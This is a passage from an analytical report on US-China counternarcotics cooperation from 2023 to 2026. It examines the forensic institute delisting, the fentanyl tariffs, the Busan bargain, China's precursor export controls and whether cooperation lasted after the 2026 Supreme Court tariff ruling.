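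Miller's own explanation made the removal sound more like a trade. *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation* (Ching, 2023) reports that he called it appropriate "given the steps China was willing to take" on precursors. Washington would not have needed to weigh China's offer if it had only been clearing away a practical difficulty.

### Whether Washington sold a human rights sanction for promises

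The critics' best evidence is that Washington never claimed the institute had changed. Sourabh Gupta calls the removal a "rarest-of-rare case" of an adversary's state body coming off the list while the reasons for listing it still held. The rule refers only to "a removal proposal and review", not to Xinjiang or drugs. Louisa Greve of the Uyghur Human Rights Project said the institute had taken part in the involuntary collection of DNA from Tibetans and Uyghurs, according to Big News Network's *Biden eases sanctions to gain China's help on drug crisis* (2023).

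China's promises were much vaguer. Reuters' *Biden removes sanctions from Chinese institute in push for fentanyl help* (2023) reported that the White House did not respond when Reuters asked what Beijing had pledged beyond the working group. The House Republicans had argued in August that China owed its help "without preconditions", partly because the UN had already voted to control three of the precursors. They also described the demand as part of China's continued efforts to link unrelated issues as a negotiating tactic.

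Four Republican senators, including J.D. Vance, wrote on 1 December that the administration had rewarded China "preemptively". They asked Commerce to put the institute back on the list until China stopped producing fentanyl precursors (Senator Blackburn's office, 2023).

"Preemptively" is too strong. China had started reporting suspicious shipments before the removal, and it issued its circular at almost the same time. But these steps were small and easy to reverse, and China had yet to do most of what the United States wanted. The senators' alternative was probably unworkable. Many precursors have lawful uses, so China could not be expected to stop making them, and Beijing had refused even to discuss cooperation while the listing remained in place.

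The removal was mostly a concession to get Beijing to resume cooperation. It may have eased a real difficulty at the laboratory, but Chinese and American police could have done most of their joint work without it if Beijing had let them. Miller was still right that the listing stood in the way, because China had chosen to treat it as an obstacle.

Washington gave up fairly little at Woodside. The rule removed one institute from the list and left on it the eight companies that Commerce had listed alongside it. A majority of the committee could still legally put the institute back. Uyghur advocates objected on principle. Rayhan Asat, a Uyghur human rights lawyer, acknowledged to Reuters that fentanyl was urgent but asked why Washington could not deal with both issues.

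China had other reasons to return besides the concession. Brookings gives most weight to China's wish for steadier relations with Washington at a time of slow economic growth, and also credits American pressure during 2023. In July the United States launched a coalition against synthetic drugs that nearly 100 countries joined and China did not. In September it put China on its annual list of major drug-producing and transit countries. It also indicted Chinese chemical sellers and denied visas to some officials and executives. This pressure may help explain why China settled for so little, but China held to its condition until Washington met it.

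### The Counternarcotics Working Group

The Justice Department led the American side of earlier versions of the group, which Brookings describes as mostly "platforms for mutual recrimination". The 2024 version had more senior American leadership. Jennifer Daskal, deputy homeland security adviser at the White House, led the delegation to Beijing, which included officials from the White House drug policy office and the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. Milgram of the DEA and Robinson of the State Department were due to go with her.

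Wang Xiaohong, the minister of public security, met Daskal in Beijing on the day of the meeting. The White House statement on the meeting does not list the Chinese members or name any subgroups like those of the older Joint Liaison Group.

According to the statement, the two sides stressed the need to coordinate police action, stop the misuse of precursors and pill presses, pursue traffickers' money and work together in international bodies. They also discussed sharing information regularly. Brookings reports that China agreed to cooperate on pill press exports and money laundering, after long resisting cooperation on both, and that Chinese bank representatives attended some of the side meetings.

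If the DEA suspects the chemical seller in Wuhan, American officials can now give the seller's name to the MPS and ask later what happened. Chinese police may close the firm, question its owner or decide that it broke no law. The group gives Americans a regular occasion to complain if nothing happens, which they lacked during the suspension. But the prosecutor in Ohio still can't get the seller's bank records through the group in a form she can use in court.

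American officials told reporters on 28 January that they wanted the group to keep up pressure, pass on the names of suspect companies and "encourage independent action" by China, according to the White House transcript. They did not mention any duty to answer requests, any deadline for answering or any penalty for ignoring them. They also hoped China would make chemical sellers check their customers' identities. China had told American diplomats that such rules were too costly, Brookings reports, and the group had no means of imposing them.

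### What followed in 2024

Drug-testing experts from the two countries held exchanges in February and March, according to China Daily (2024). These exchanges fitted the State Department's account of the listing better than any other part of the restored cooperation, because identifying drugs is a forensic laboratory's work.

Rahul Gupta led a delegation to Beijing on 19 and 20 June and met Wang Xiaohong. During the visit China announced it would control 46 more substances, including several synthetic opioids. The two governments also agreed to set up a direct line to warn each other about newly detected drugs, and planned another exchange between scientists for later that month. The White House statement on the visit mentions no new American concession, so the delisting may have been enough to keep the cooperation going for at least seven months.

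The 46 substances were drugs, though, and Washington's main complaint was about precursors. In September China reportedly controlled the three fentanyl precursors that the UN had listed in March 2022. If so, China took about two and a half years to do something that the drug conventions already required, and that it should have done without getting anything in return.

In November the older Bilateral Drug Intelligence Working Group met again, in Shanghai. Biden and Xi met in Peru the same month, and the White House said they reviewed progress on counternarcotics and military communication since Woodside.

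Brookings had warned early in the year that China might expect further rewards, such as quick removal from the US list of major drug-producing and transit countries, and might scale back its help if it did not get them.

### The other seven measures

The table shows which of the eight halted contacts the two governments had publicly restored around the time of Woodside, and what Washington visibly gave in return for each.

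| Halted on 5 August 2022 | Agreed or resumed | American concession |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between theater commanders | Agreed 15 November 2023, by telephone | None in the summit readout |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Agreed 15 November 2023 | None in the summit readout |
| Military maritime safety meetings | Agreed 15 November 2023 | None in the summit readout |
| Repatriation of illegal immigrants | Not mentioned in the summit readout | None mentioned |
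| Legal assistance in criminal matters | Not mentioned in the summit readout | None mentioned |
| Action against transnational crime | Only drug-related work, through the Working Group | The delisting, as far as drugs are concerned |
| Counternarcotics | Agreed 15 November 2023; Working Group met 30 January 2024 | Institute of Forensic Science delisted 16 November 2023 |
| Climate talks | Envoy in Beijing July 2023; joint statement 14 November 2023 | None in the summit readout |

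Only the drug channel's restoration came with a visible American concession. China may have restored the military contacts without holding out for a concession because those contacts protect China too. Senior officers were already talking by 21 December, when the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff held a video call with his Chinese counterpart. China removed one obstacle itself by appointing a defense minister who was not under American sanctions.

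The United States needed China's help on drugs more than China needed American help, so it tended to make concessions to get it. Washington wanted Chinese help on climate just as much, but China had its own reasons to cut emissions and discussed the issue without a comparable U.S. concession.

The record is thinnest on legal assistance. In its fact sheet of 16 November, the White House said that China had committed to restart "key law enforcement cooperation", but did not specify which kinds. The Justice Department's counselor for international affairs was due to join the delegation in January, so legal assistance may have come up in Beijing, but the White House statement on the meeting does not mention it. China may have quietly begun to answer requests for evidence again, since the 2000 agreement was still in force and ministries can resume routine work without a summit. Its reply to the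 American request about case leads in December 2023 does not show that it had done so, because police can check a lead without a formal request for evidence.

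## Tariffs as pressure for cooperation in 2025

In 2023 the Biden administration lifted a sanction to get China back to counternarcotics talks. Donald Trump, who returned to the presidency in January 2025, instead imposed an extra 10% tariff on Chinese goods from 4 February, saying Beijing was failing to stop fentanyl precursors. He doubled this fentanyl tariff a month later, then cut it back to 10% in November after meeting Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea.

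### Paying for cooperation and punishing its absence

Washington offered China a benefit in exchange for cooperation when it delisted the Institute of Forensic Science, whereas tariffs make China worse off until it cooperates.

Tariffs and payments also differ in cost. A payment costs Washington nothing if China turns it down, while a tariff costs the United States more the longer China holds out, because American importers pay the duty and China can retaliate against American exporters. But if China gives in quickly, a tariff is cheaper for Washington than a payment, because Washington gives up only a duty it wasn't charging a few weeks earlier.

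Once Washington offers to remove the duty, it serves as both a penalty and an incentive. If Beijing can get the duty cut from 20% to 10% by requiring licenses for some chemical exports, it will weigh the value of the cut against the trouble of licensing, just as it would if Washington offered to lower a decades-old tariff. Chinese officials may resent making concessions for relief they didn't need in January, but the cut is worth the same to their exporters.

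Such an offer can also discourage cooperation. If China expects a reward for new chemical controls, it has a reason to delay them until it can trade them in a negotiation. Washington also has a reason to keep the duty even after China has acted, because lifting it would give up leverage.

### The test for removing the tariff

Trump signed the first order, *Imposing Duties To Address the Synthetic Opioid Supply Chain* (Federal Register, 2025), on 1 February. In it, he extended a national emergency to cover China's failure to "arrest, seize, detain, or otherwise intercept" precursor suppliers, money launderers and drugs. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the Supreme Court ruled on that use of the law in 2026.

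Trump argued that China's government had the police and surveillance to severely reduce the fentanyl trade but was unwilling to do so. He also accused the Chinese Communist Party of subsidizing chemical companies to export fentanyl and its precursors. The State Department has been more cautious, saying it has no evidence that the Chinese government deliberately directs drug shipments to the United States, as Liu (2026) reminded Congress in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*.

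The order also required the secretary of homeland security to tell the president of any sign that China had taken "adequate steps to alleviate the opioid crisis through cooperative actions". If the president then determined that China had done enough, the tariff would end.

Trump did not specify how many sellers China had to arrest, which chemicals it had to control or how far deaths had to fall, and he alone would decide whether its steps were adequate. The wording also mixes China's actions with outcomes in the United States. China could close every seller the DEA named, and the crisis might still continue because Mexican producers had found suppliers in another country. Elsewhere in the order, Trump wrote that ending the emergency would take Beijing's "full compliance and cooperation", a much higher standard than adequate steps.

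A vague test for lowering the tariff lets Washington keep asking for more. It also weakens Beijing's incentive to cooperate, since Beijing can't tell which measure would lead to a reduction.

Trump first applied the test on 3 March, 27 days after the duty took effect. In the White House's *Further Amendment to Duties Addressing the Synthetic Opioid Supply Chain* (2025), he determined that China had not taken adequate steps and that the crisis "has not abated", and raised the rate to 20%. Chinese police could have arrested some sellers in that time, but putting a new chemical under control takes longer because six agencies issue the notice together and the State Council, China's cabinet, has to approve it.

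The finding that the crisis had not abated was also doubtful. The toll was still terrible, but US deaths from synthetic opioids had fallen by about a third before the tariff existed, from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024, according to the final figures that Liu cites.

In November Trump halved the tariff to 10% "in light of the PRC's commitment" to control fentanyl chemicals, according to the Federal Register's *Modifying Duties Addressing the Synthetic Opioid Supply Chain* (2025). The February order had asked for action, but Trump now accepted a promise, without finding that China had taken adequate steps. He kept the power to change the new order if China broke that promise.

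### Beijing's answer

China retaliated mainly through trade. The tariffs it announced from 4 March onward covered American products including chicken, wheat, corn, cotton, soybeans, pork, beef and dairy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). China also put some American companies on its end-user and unreliable-entity lists.

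Also on 4 March, China's State Council Information Office published a white paper defending the country's record, *Controlling Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). It claimed that in 2019 China became the first country to control all fentanyl-related substances, and that it had detected no smuggling of them abroad since. It also claimed that China had controlled every fentanyl precursor the UN listed before 2024. American officials largely agree about finished fentanyl. The claim about precursors is accurate, but it makes China's record look better than it was, because China was late to control the three that the UN listed in March 2022.

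The same day, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China was ready for practical cooperation "based on equality and mutual respect" but opposed American "pressuring, threatening and blackmailing" over fentanyl (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on China Releasing the White Paper*, 2025).

The implied argument, that tariffs damage the cooperation they are meant to produce, has some merit. A Chinese minister who offers help while the tariffs are in force may appear to be giving in to a threat, which makes helping politically harder. The tariffs also involve American trade officials in what had been police business.

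However, China did not act on the argument by announcing a new suspension. The white paper describes the channel as working, with a daily hotline between the MPS's Narcotics Control Bureau and its American counterparts, including the DEA, and reports more than 100 exchanges of information since the start of 2024. Liu notes that American statements contain too little detail to check what those exchanges achieved, but Beijing at least wanted to be seen as cooperating on the day the tariff doubled.

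In August 2022, China had suspended counternarcotics cooperation over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which was unrelated to drugs. A likely reason it did not do so again in 2025 is that a suspension would have seemed to confirm Trump's accusation and closed off the easiest way to get the tariff removed. China could also hurt American farmers and manufacturers directly while continuing to cooperate on drugs.

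It is unclear whether the Counternarcotics Working Group met in 2025. The last meeting listed in the white paper was a meeting of senior officials, held in the United States on 31 July 2024. Neither government seems to have publicized another during the tariff dispute. If the group did not meet, the two countries negotiated their most important drug measures of the year elsewhere, and the evidence suggests they did so in the trade talks.

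### What China did before any tariff relief

China introduced two sets of drug controls in the summer of 2025, while the tariff stood at 20%.

The first covered nitazenes, a family of strong synthetic opioids chemically different from fentanyl. China controlled the whole family from 1 July, together with 12 other substances (Wang, *China to regulate all nitazene-related substances*, 2025). It used a generic definition, as it had for fentanyl in 2019 (UNODC, *Announcement of class scheduling of 'nitazene' analogues*, 2025). Shan Yehua of China's narcotics control commission gave a domestic reason for the decision, saying the commission had found people abusing new substitutes for the 46 substances it had controlled a year earlier.

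The second covered 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone, two chemicals from which producers can make fentanyl by a longer route. A notice from China's Ministry of Public Security dated 20 June, *关于将4-哌啶酮和1-叔丁氧羰基-4-哌啶酮列为易制毒化学品管理的公告* (2025), put both under control from 20 July. Under the rules for this class, described in the white paper, makers and traders must report within 30 days what they produce and sell, and the local police must approve purchases and transport.

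China had to do the second of these regardless of the tariffs, because the UN had listed both chemicals in 2024. According to the March white paper, work on them was already under way. The paper came out a month after the first tariff, so it doesn't prove that the work began before the tariff, but it is hard to believe that six agencies had only started in February.

The tariff may still have made China act faster. China controlled the two piperidones no more than 19 months after the UN listed them, compared with about 30 months for the previous three chemicals. But the 30 months included the suspension, when China had little reason to please Washington, so the restored relationship could explain the improvement just as well.

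Washington did not reward either step, and it kept the duty at 20% for more than three months after the piperidone controls took effect. Beijing may have hoped to earn relief by acting first, but Washington cut the tariff only when Beijing offered controls as part of a deal.

### The Busan bargain

American and Chinese trade negotiators worked out the terms of the deal in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October. The table combines the accounts of the deal published by the White House and China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM).

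| | Promised on fentanyl | Bundled with it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Stop shipments of certain chemicals to North America; strictly control exports of certain others to all countries | Suspend the rare earth export controls announced on 9 October; ease exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite; suspend retaliatory tariffs announced since 4 March; buy at least 12 million metric tons of US soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years; suspend countermeasures against US shipping; end investigations of US chip companies |
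| United States | Cut the fentanyl tariff from 20% to 10% from 10 November | Keep higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026; suspend for one year a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones; suspend port fees on Chinese ships for one year |

The White House account put fentanyl first among China's commitments. MOFCOM's account mentioned "anti-drug cooperation on fentanyl" only once, near the end, without naming any chemicals or measures.

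The two accounts also differ on the reason for the tariff cut. Trump's order describes it as a response to China's promise on drugs, while the Chinese account pairs it with "corresponding adjustments" to China's own retaliatory measures. Beijing could therefore tell its public that it had exchanged one tariff concession for another, rather than offering help on drugs in return for tariff relief.

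The White House may also have overstated what it got. It announced that China would issue general licenses for gallium and several other materials, and described this as the "de facto removal" of the export controls. The law firm Hogan Lovells advised its clients that exporters would still need a license for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and that China had only gone back to reviewing applications as normal. This discrepancy is a reason to look closely at what China did on fentanyl.

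### The license rule for 13 chemicals

On 10 November, the day the tariff cut took effect, MOFCOM and four other agencies began requiring licenses to export 13 precursors to the United States, Mexico or Canada. Exports to other countries still need no license, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China export controlled more fentanyl precursor to enforce the Kuala Lumpur Deal* (2025).

The agencies did this by extending China's existing system, which required licenses to export certain precursors to particular countries. Global Sanctions' *China adds US, Mexico & Canada adds precursor chemicals to export control list* (2025) reports that the system had previously covered only Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan. Those three countries have a separate list of 41 mostly common chemicals, such as acetic acid and hydrogen peroxide.

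The rule covers more than 13 chemicals. Of the 13 entries listed in ChemRadar's *Attention for Exports to the U.S., Mexico, and Canada* (2025), eleven are single chemicals and their salts, and the last two are families of derivatives. One family derives from 4-piperidone and the other from 4-AP, which China had already controlled. A seller who attaches a small chemical group to either chemical, to be removed later in a Mexican laboratory, may now need a license even if that exact compound isn't listed. This partly addresses the substitution problem that had weakened earlier precursor controls.

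The rule has an obvious gap because it covers only exports to listed countries. Suppose the chemical seller in Wuhan used to mail one of the 13 substances directly to Mexico. She now needs a license, which requires the MPS and MOFCOM to review her documents, and she is unlikely to get one to supply a trafficker. But she can send the substance without a license to a broker in an unlisted country, who can then forward it to Mexico.

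The rule is unlikely to produce many license applications. The white paper reports that Chinese firms had no recorded applications to export the five fentanyl precursors already under control. The controls may have ended the trade, but the lack of applications is weak evidence of that, because smugglers don't usually apply for licenses. The rule's main practical value is that an unlicensed shipment to Mexico now breaks Chinese law, so Beijing can't dismiss an American complaint by saying the sale was legal.

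The narcotics control commission also warned exporters that day to pay attention to the laws of importing countries, and named the United States, Canada and Mexico as high-risk destinations, according to WTO Center's *China tightens control over precursor chemical exports*. The commission had issued a similar warning within hours of the delisting in 2023. *China updates export control list of precursor chemicals* (Yang, 2026) reports that China added three more chemicals to the North American list in May 2026, bringing the total to 16.

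### Patel's visit to Beijing

FBI Director Kash Patel flew to Beijing on 7 November and held talks the next day, according to *FBI chief visited China to talk fentanyl, law enforcement, sources say* (Chen and Slodkowski, 2025). He met Xu Datong, a vice minister of public security. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Patel called the talks the first by an FBI director in China in ten years.

Neither government announced the trip. On Monday a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said he was not aware of it, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Beijing's new export rule came out the same day, so Beijing may have wanted the rule to look like its own decision.

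Patel was less reserved, telling reporters on 12 November that his trip had produced an agreement and that China had "fully designated and listed all 13 precursors utilized to make fentanyl", according to Reuters. But Trump had already signed the order on 4 November to cut the tariff, citing China's commitment, so the trip can't have produced the main bargain. It may have settled details such as which chemicals went on the list.

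The rest of his claim was also too broad. Producers can make fentanyl from chemicals outside the 13, including the two most immediate precursors, NPP and ANPP, which China controls under older rules. Some reports claimed more than he had. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says China agreed to stop production of fentanyl ingredients* (2025) described a halt to production, but the published rule only restricts exports.

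Patel added that China had agreed to control seven "chemical subsidiaries" also used to make the drug, but he did not name them. By July 2025 China had already put seven fentanyl precursors under national control, the five in the white paper and the two piperidones. Exporters need a permit to send such chemicals anywhere in the world, which resembles the second half of China's promise at Busan. If these are the seven that Patel meant, the United States rewarded China in November for controls it had completed by July. But he may have meant other substances.

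### What ten percentage points were worth

The American concession was much larger in 2025 than in 2023. The US Census Bureau recorded about $440 billion of goods imports from China in 2024, but trade shrank under the tariffs. If imports settle at $300 billion a year and the duty applies to all of them, cutting it by ten percentage points is worth roughly $30 billion a year.

China gains only part of that. American importers pay the duty, and it hurts Chinese exporters only to the extent that they cut their prices or lose sales. If exporters had been absorbing a fifth of the duty through lower prices, the tariff cut would be worth $6 billion a year to them, plus the value of any sales they recovered.

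The 2023 concession was worth far less commercially than the tariff cut. It let one police institute buy American goods without a special license. According to the white paper, China's narcotics laboratories employ a little over 650 technical specialists. Even buying each of them a new $100,000 American instrument every year would total only about $65 million a year. The tariff cut would be worth about 90 times as much on the cautious estimate and about 460 times as much on the full one.

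This comparison leaves out the political value of the delisting, which may have been most of what China wanted. It also depends on the starting point. The cut saved up to $30 billion a year compared with October 2025, but Chinese goods still faced an extra 10% duty compared with January 2025. China had therefore made new commitments on drugs and ended up worse off than before the dispute. This is why imposing a penalty and then lifting half of it in return for commitments is attractive to Washington.

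### Whether the pressure worked

The license rule is the best evidence that tariff pressure led China to cooperate. No UN decision obliged China to restrict those 13 entries. The rule covers the three countries Washington cared about, and it took effect on the same day as the tariff cut. Chinese officials probably did not choose that date and those destinations independently.

The summer controls are weaker evidence that tariffs produced cooperation. China had a UN obligation to control the piperidones and a domestic reason to control nitazenes, and it got no tariff relief for either. The license rule also took Beijing little effort because the system already existed. In 2024, when no fentanyl tariff was in force, China had added 24 substances to the same system for its older list of countries.

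Comparison with 2024 makes the tariff pressure look even less effective. In the year after the delisting, China controlled 46 new drugs and seven more precursor chemicals. In 2025, while facing a tariff on all its exports to the United States, it introduced about as much new regulation. But some of the 2024 measures were long overdue, and China may have taken the easiest ones first, so it might have done less in 2025 without the tariff.

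The Busan deal bundled several issues, which makes it harder to credit the tariff with even the chemical license rule. China had announced sweeping controls on rare earths three weeks before the meeting, and American manufacturers needed those materials. Trump may have lowered the fentanyl tariff mainly to restore the supply of rare earths, with the license rule as an extra that let him present the cut as a victory over drugs. The fentanyl tariff was one of the few duties he could lower by citing a Chinese concession that American voters cared about.

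The tariff probably led China to issue the license rule sooner and aim it at North America. It probably had little to do with the nitazene and piperidone controls, except perhaps to speed them up. Liu similarly writes that the pressure may have accelerated changes to China's lists, but that the public record does not yet show lasting disruption of the trade.

She also points out that tariffs do not identify suppliers, brokers or money launderers. The duty fell on Chinese furniture makers as heavily as on anyone, while the seller in Wuhan may declare her parcels as something else and pay almost nothing. The tariff could affect the seller only if Beijing decided that relief from it was worth a police investigation. Beijing could more easily publish a longer list of chemicals, which Washington would see the same day. An investigation in Wuhan might take months and never become public.

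## Whether cooperation outlasts the incentive that restored it

The fentanyl tariff lasted just over a year. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency law behind it does not allow a president to impose tariffs. Beijing no longer had to control any chemicals to get the tariff lifted, so the actions of Chinese police over the following months are some evidence of why they had been cooperating.

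### Two tests of durability

A channel is durable to the extent that it keeps working when relations worsen or when the incentive that restored it disappears. It can survive one of these and not the other. If China cooperates only to earn tariff relief, its police might keep cooperating during a quarrel over Taiwan while relief is on offer, then stop once a court abolishes the tariff. If China cooperates because it wants good relations with Washington, the quarrel would affect cooperation much more than the court ruling would.

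August 2022 was a political test, and the channel failed it, though little was left of the drug work by then.

China received its reward for restoring cooperation in 2023 when Washington delisted the Institute of Forensic Science. Some of the incentive remained, because the Commerce Department could have listed the institute again if China had stopped helping. The incentive disappeared in 2026, and Trump could not restore it under the same law.

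### The ruling and the Busan bargain

Trump had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate" imports during a national emergency. Six of the nine justices held that this does not include taxing them. According to Mondaq (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, that a tariff is a tax, and that the act mentions neither tariffs nor duties. The decision covered the fentanyl duties on Chinese, Mexican and Canadian goods as well as the worldwide "reciprocal" tariffs. Customs officers stopped collecting both on 24 February.

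At Busan, Trump had halved the fentanyl tariff to 10% and kept the option of changing it if China broke its promise. The ruling ended both the remaining tariff and that threat. The first ten-point cut may have been worth up to $30 billion a year, and China now got a second without doing anything in return.

Two lower courts had ruled against the tariffs before the Busan meeting, so Chinese negotiators may have suspected that the duty they were seeking relief from would not last. The incentive had therefore probably begun to weaken before the later ruling, which makes the comparison between the months before and after that ruling less clear.

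The same day, Trump replaced the lost tariffs with a 10% surcharge on most imports from all countries. He imposed it under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows such surcharges for up to 150 days. It was due to expire on 24 July, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs; Temporary Section 122 Surcharge Now Applies* (2026). Chinese goods therefore still faced a new duty, but it also applied to China's competitors, and Beijing could not reduce it by arresting chemical sellers.

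The Spokesman-Review's *China restricts chemical exports to U.S. in fentanyl crackdown* described the 10% fentanyl tariff as still in place in May, which can't be right after the ruling. It may have been describing the surcharge, which was also 10%.

### What China's behavior should show

China might cooperate for any of three reasons, which lead to different predictions.

| Why China cooperates | After the fentanyl tariff ends | In a serious quarrel with Washington |
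|---|---|---|
| To get relief from the tariff | Effort falls | Effort continues while relief is on offer |
| To keep relations with Washington stable | Little change while relations are good | Effort falls or stops |
| Because the work serves China's own police | Little change | Little change |

Chinese officials could hold all three motives at once, but the ruling still provides a partial test, as the table shows. If their effort fell after the ruling in February 2026, tariff relief was probably their main motive. If their effort held up, that explanation is less likely, but the other two remain possible, and only a quarrel between the two countries could distinguish them.

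### Contacts before the ruling

The two governments were expanding their contacts in the weeks before the decision. In January 2026 the FBI and the MPS set up a counternarcotics working group, according to the DEA's *Chinese Nationals Arrested in China* (2026). Until then the DEA had handled most drug work with China, so the new group gave Chinese police a second American agency to deal with directly.

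The FBI and the MPS now have four such groups, covering drugs, online fraud, violent crime against children, and fugitives, according to 玉渊谭天's *禁毒合作写入成果共识，中美还可以做更多事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster.

The older drug intelligence group met in the United States from 10 to 12 February, according to The News International's *US, China held anti-narcotics, intelligence meeting* (2026), which cited Chinese state media. The meeting ended eight days before the ruling. It was the group's eleventh meeting and its first since November 2024, so one of the channel's main meetings lapsed for all of 2025 even though China never suspended the channel during that year's tariff fight.

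### Contacts after the ruling

One case began before the ruling and ended after it. At the February meeting, which the DEA hosted in Colorado, American officials presented evidence on a supplier in China who was mailing a strong opioid to the United States. Chinese police arrested him in April, according to the DEA's *Chinese National and Las Vegas Man Charged* (2026). By then the tariff had been gone for well over a month. If Beijing had wanted only tariff relief, the MPS could have ignored the request, and it would have taken Washington a long time to be sure of that.

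Another case took place entirely after the ruling. The United States passed on information about two Chinese suspects in early May, and Chinese police arrested 21 people in mid-August, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). The DEA confirmed the arrests and said the new FBI–MPS group had contributed to them.

The American indictments of March 2026 are weaker evidence. The Justice Department charged two Chinese pharmaceutical companies and six Chinese citizens in a fentanyl case, and officials said the MPS had provided intelligence, according to Fox News' *Patel says China to tighten controls on fentanyl chemicals*. A case of that size takes months to prepare, so the MPS may well have sent its intelligence before the ruling.

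China also kept issuing new rules. On 22 May it extended its export license rule for North America to three more fentanyl precursors. It changed the list of covered chemicals again on 22 September, apparently to add two more. By then it had also made the orphines, a family of synthetic opioids, controlled substances.

Police leaders also continued to meet. FBI Director Kash Patel held talks with a vice minister in November 2025 and met the minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, in Beijing on 24 July 2026. Reuters' *China's top police chief and FBI director pledge closer law enforcement cooperation* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Public Security described recent joint work on drugs, fraud, money laundering, fugitives and the repatriation of illegal immigrants. China had suspended cooperation on repatriation in August 2022, but it had resumed by the time of the July 2026 meeting.

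Li (2026), in *FBI director meets China’s public security chief in Beijing on crime crackdown*, reported that Patel listed "shutting off fentanyl precursor pipelines" on social media as one of the visit's aims. Chinese officers have also visited the United States and FBI agents have gone to China to work on cases together, according to Winter (2026), in *Under Patel, FBI forges unprecedented law enforcement ties with China, Russia*.

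Trump and Xi then discussed the subject in Washington in late September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists counternarcotics among the outcomes and says the presidents commended "tangible results". Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reads like a White House fact sheet, gives the American version. It welcomes the control of orphines but gives less praise to the measures on precursors, noting the new export controls while "strongly encouraging" China to schedule those chemicals permanently. Scheduling would control the chemicals inside China as well as their export to North America.

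### How far to trust the record

Chinese effort does not seem to have fallen after February 2026, and it may have risen.

Most reports of success come from Chinese state media, which have an obvious reason to publish them, but American sources support the main points. The DEA confirmed the April and August arrests in press releases, American reporting confirmed the May export controls, and Patel described his July visit himself.

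But American officials had their own reasons to praise the cooperation in 2026. Patel had presented the partnership with the MPS as his own achievement, and Trump was preparing for meetings with Xi. Officials in that position are less likely to complain publicly about a request that China ignored. During the suspension, American officials had readily told Congress about China's refusals.

Neither government publishes a regular count of requests sent and answered, which would settle the question. The closest substitute is a Chinese figure of 29 cases and 157 suspects since 2025, reported in ECNS's *China, U.S. jointly crack transnational criminal case* (2026). It covers police work throughout China on cross-border sales of precursors and new drugs, including cases in which the United States had no part. It is also a single total, so it can't show whether arrests rose or fell after the ruling.

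### The timing of the new controls

The dates of China's export rules suggest that Beijing was responding to its dealings with Trump. It restricted the first 13 precursors on the day Trump's tariff cut took effect. It added three more a week after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, and changed the list again two days before Xi's talks with Trump in Washington in September.

The meetings between the presidents probably explain the last two dates, since the fentanyl tariff no longer existed by then and can't account for them. Chinese officials may have wanted something to show for each summit, or may have used the summits as deadlines for work already under way.

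China treated the drugs that worry its own police differently, acting in a month with no summit. On 17 June its narcotics commission announced controls on 16 substances, including the anesthetic tiletamine, after monitoring found serious abuse and a high risk of diversion in 2025, according to the Global Times (2026).

Two or three dates are too few to prove a pattern, but they fit the view that China has its own reasons to control drugs used at home, and restricts exports to North America to keep relations with Washington stable. If so, a year without summits would probably bring fewer export controls, even if the two governments had no dispute.

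### What China still stood to lose

Relief from the fentanyl tariff was only one of the things Beijing wanted from Washington. By autumn 2026, several of the others depended on a trade truce that kept coming up for renewal.

The truce agreed at Kuala Lumpur and Busan was due to expire on 10 November 2026. Huld's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents' meeting in May produced no breakthrough on it. In September the two sides agreed to extend it, but only to 10 January 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two months would give them "more time to see what we can do on the economic front", according to Reuters' *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026).

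The Global Times (2026) reports that under the extension, Washington continues to suspend port fees on Chinese ships and the rule that would expand export controls from listed companies to their affiliates. China continues to suspend a 24% tariff on American goods and restrictions on certain minerals. As of November, the two governments were still working on tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods in each direction.

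This gives China a reason to keep American officials satisfied. A Chinese minister who ended cooperation with the DEA in October would have risked bringing back the affiliates rule a few weeks before it was due to return anyway.

The United States could also impose new tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows duties against unfair trade practices without the surcharge's 150-day limit. When China prolonged the truce on 9 November, its tariff commission noted that Washington had repeatedly said it would use Section 301 to replace the tariffs the court had struck down. The commission said it would adjust China's own tariffs if that happened, and it made no threat about law enforcement cooperation. But if the United States again offers to lower a duty in return for action on fentanyl, the incentive will have been missing for only a year or so, and China may have kept cooperating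 partly because it expected a similar offer.

Beijing also hopes the calmer relationship will last. Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, judged after the May summit that Xi wants to "lock in" a truce on terms favorable to China and have it outlast Trump's presidency. Helping with drug control is an easy way to serve that aim, since it doesn't require China to give up any technology or territory.

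China has also benefited directly from police cooperation. *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the United States handed over two suspects in 2026 and received one fugitive in return.

Chinese commentators still treat law enforcement cooperation as a conditional favor. In a September commentary, 玉渊谭天 pointed out that many of the published joint cases began with an American request, and added that how far cooperation can go will depend on whether each side takes the other's needs equally seriously. Wang Yi made a similar demand about climate cooperation in 2021.

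### Quarrels that left the channel alone

Months of good relations can't show how a channel works when relations are bad. The several quarrels in 2025 and 2026 are better evidence than the ruling of whether cooperation lasts, because China had stopped cooperation over a quarrel before.

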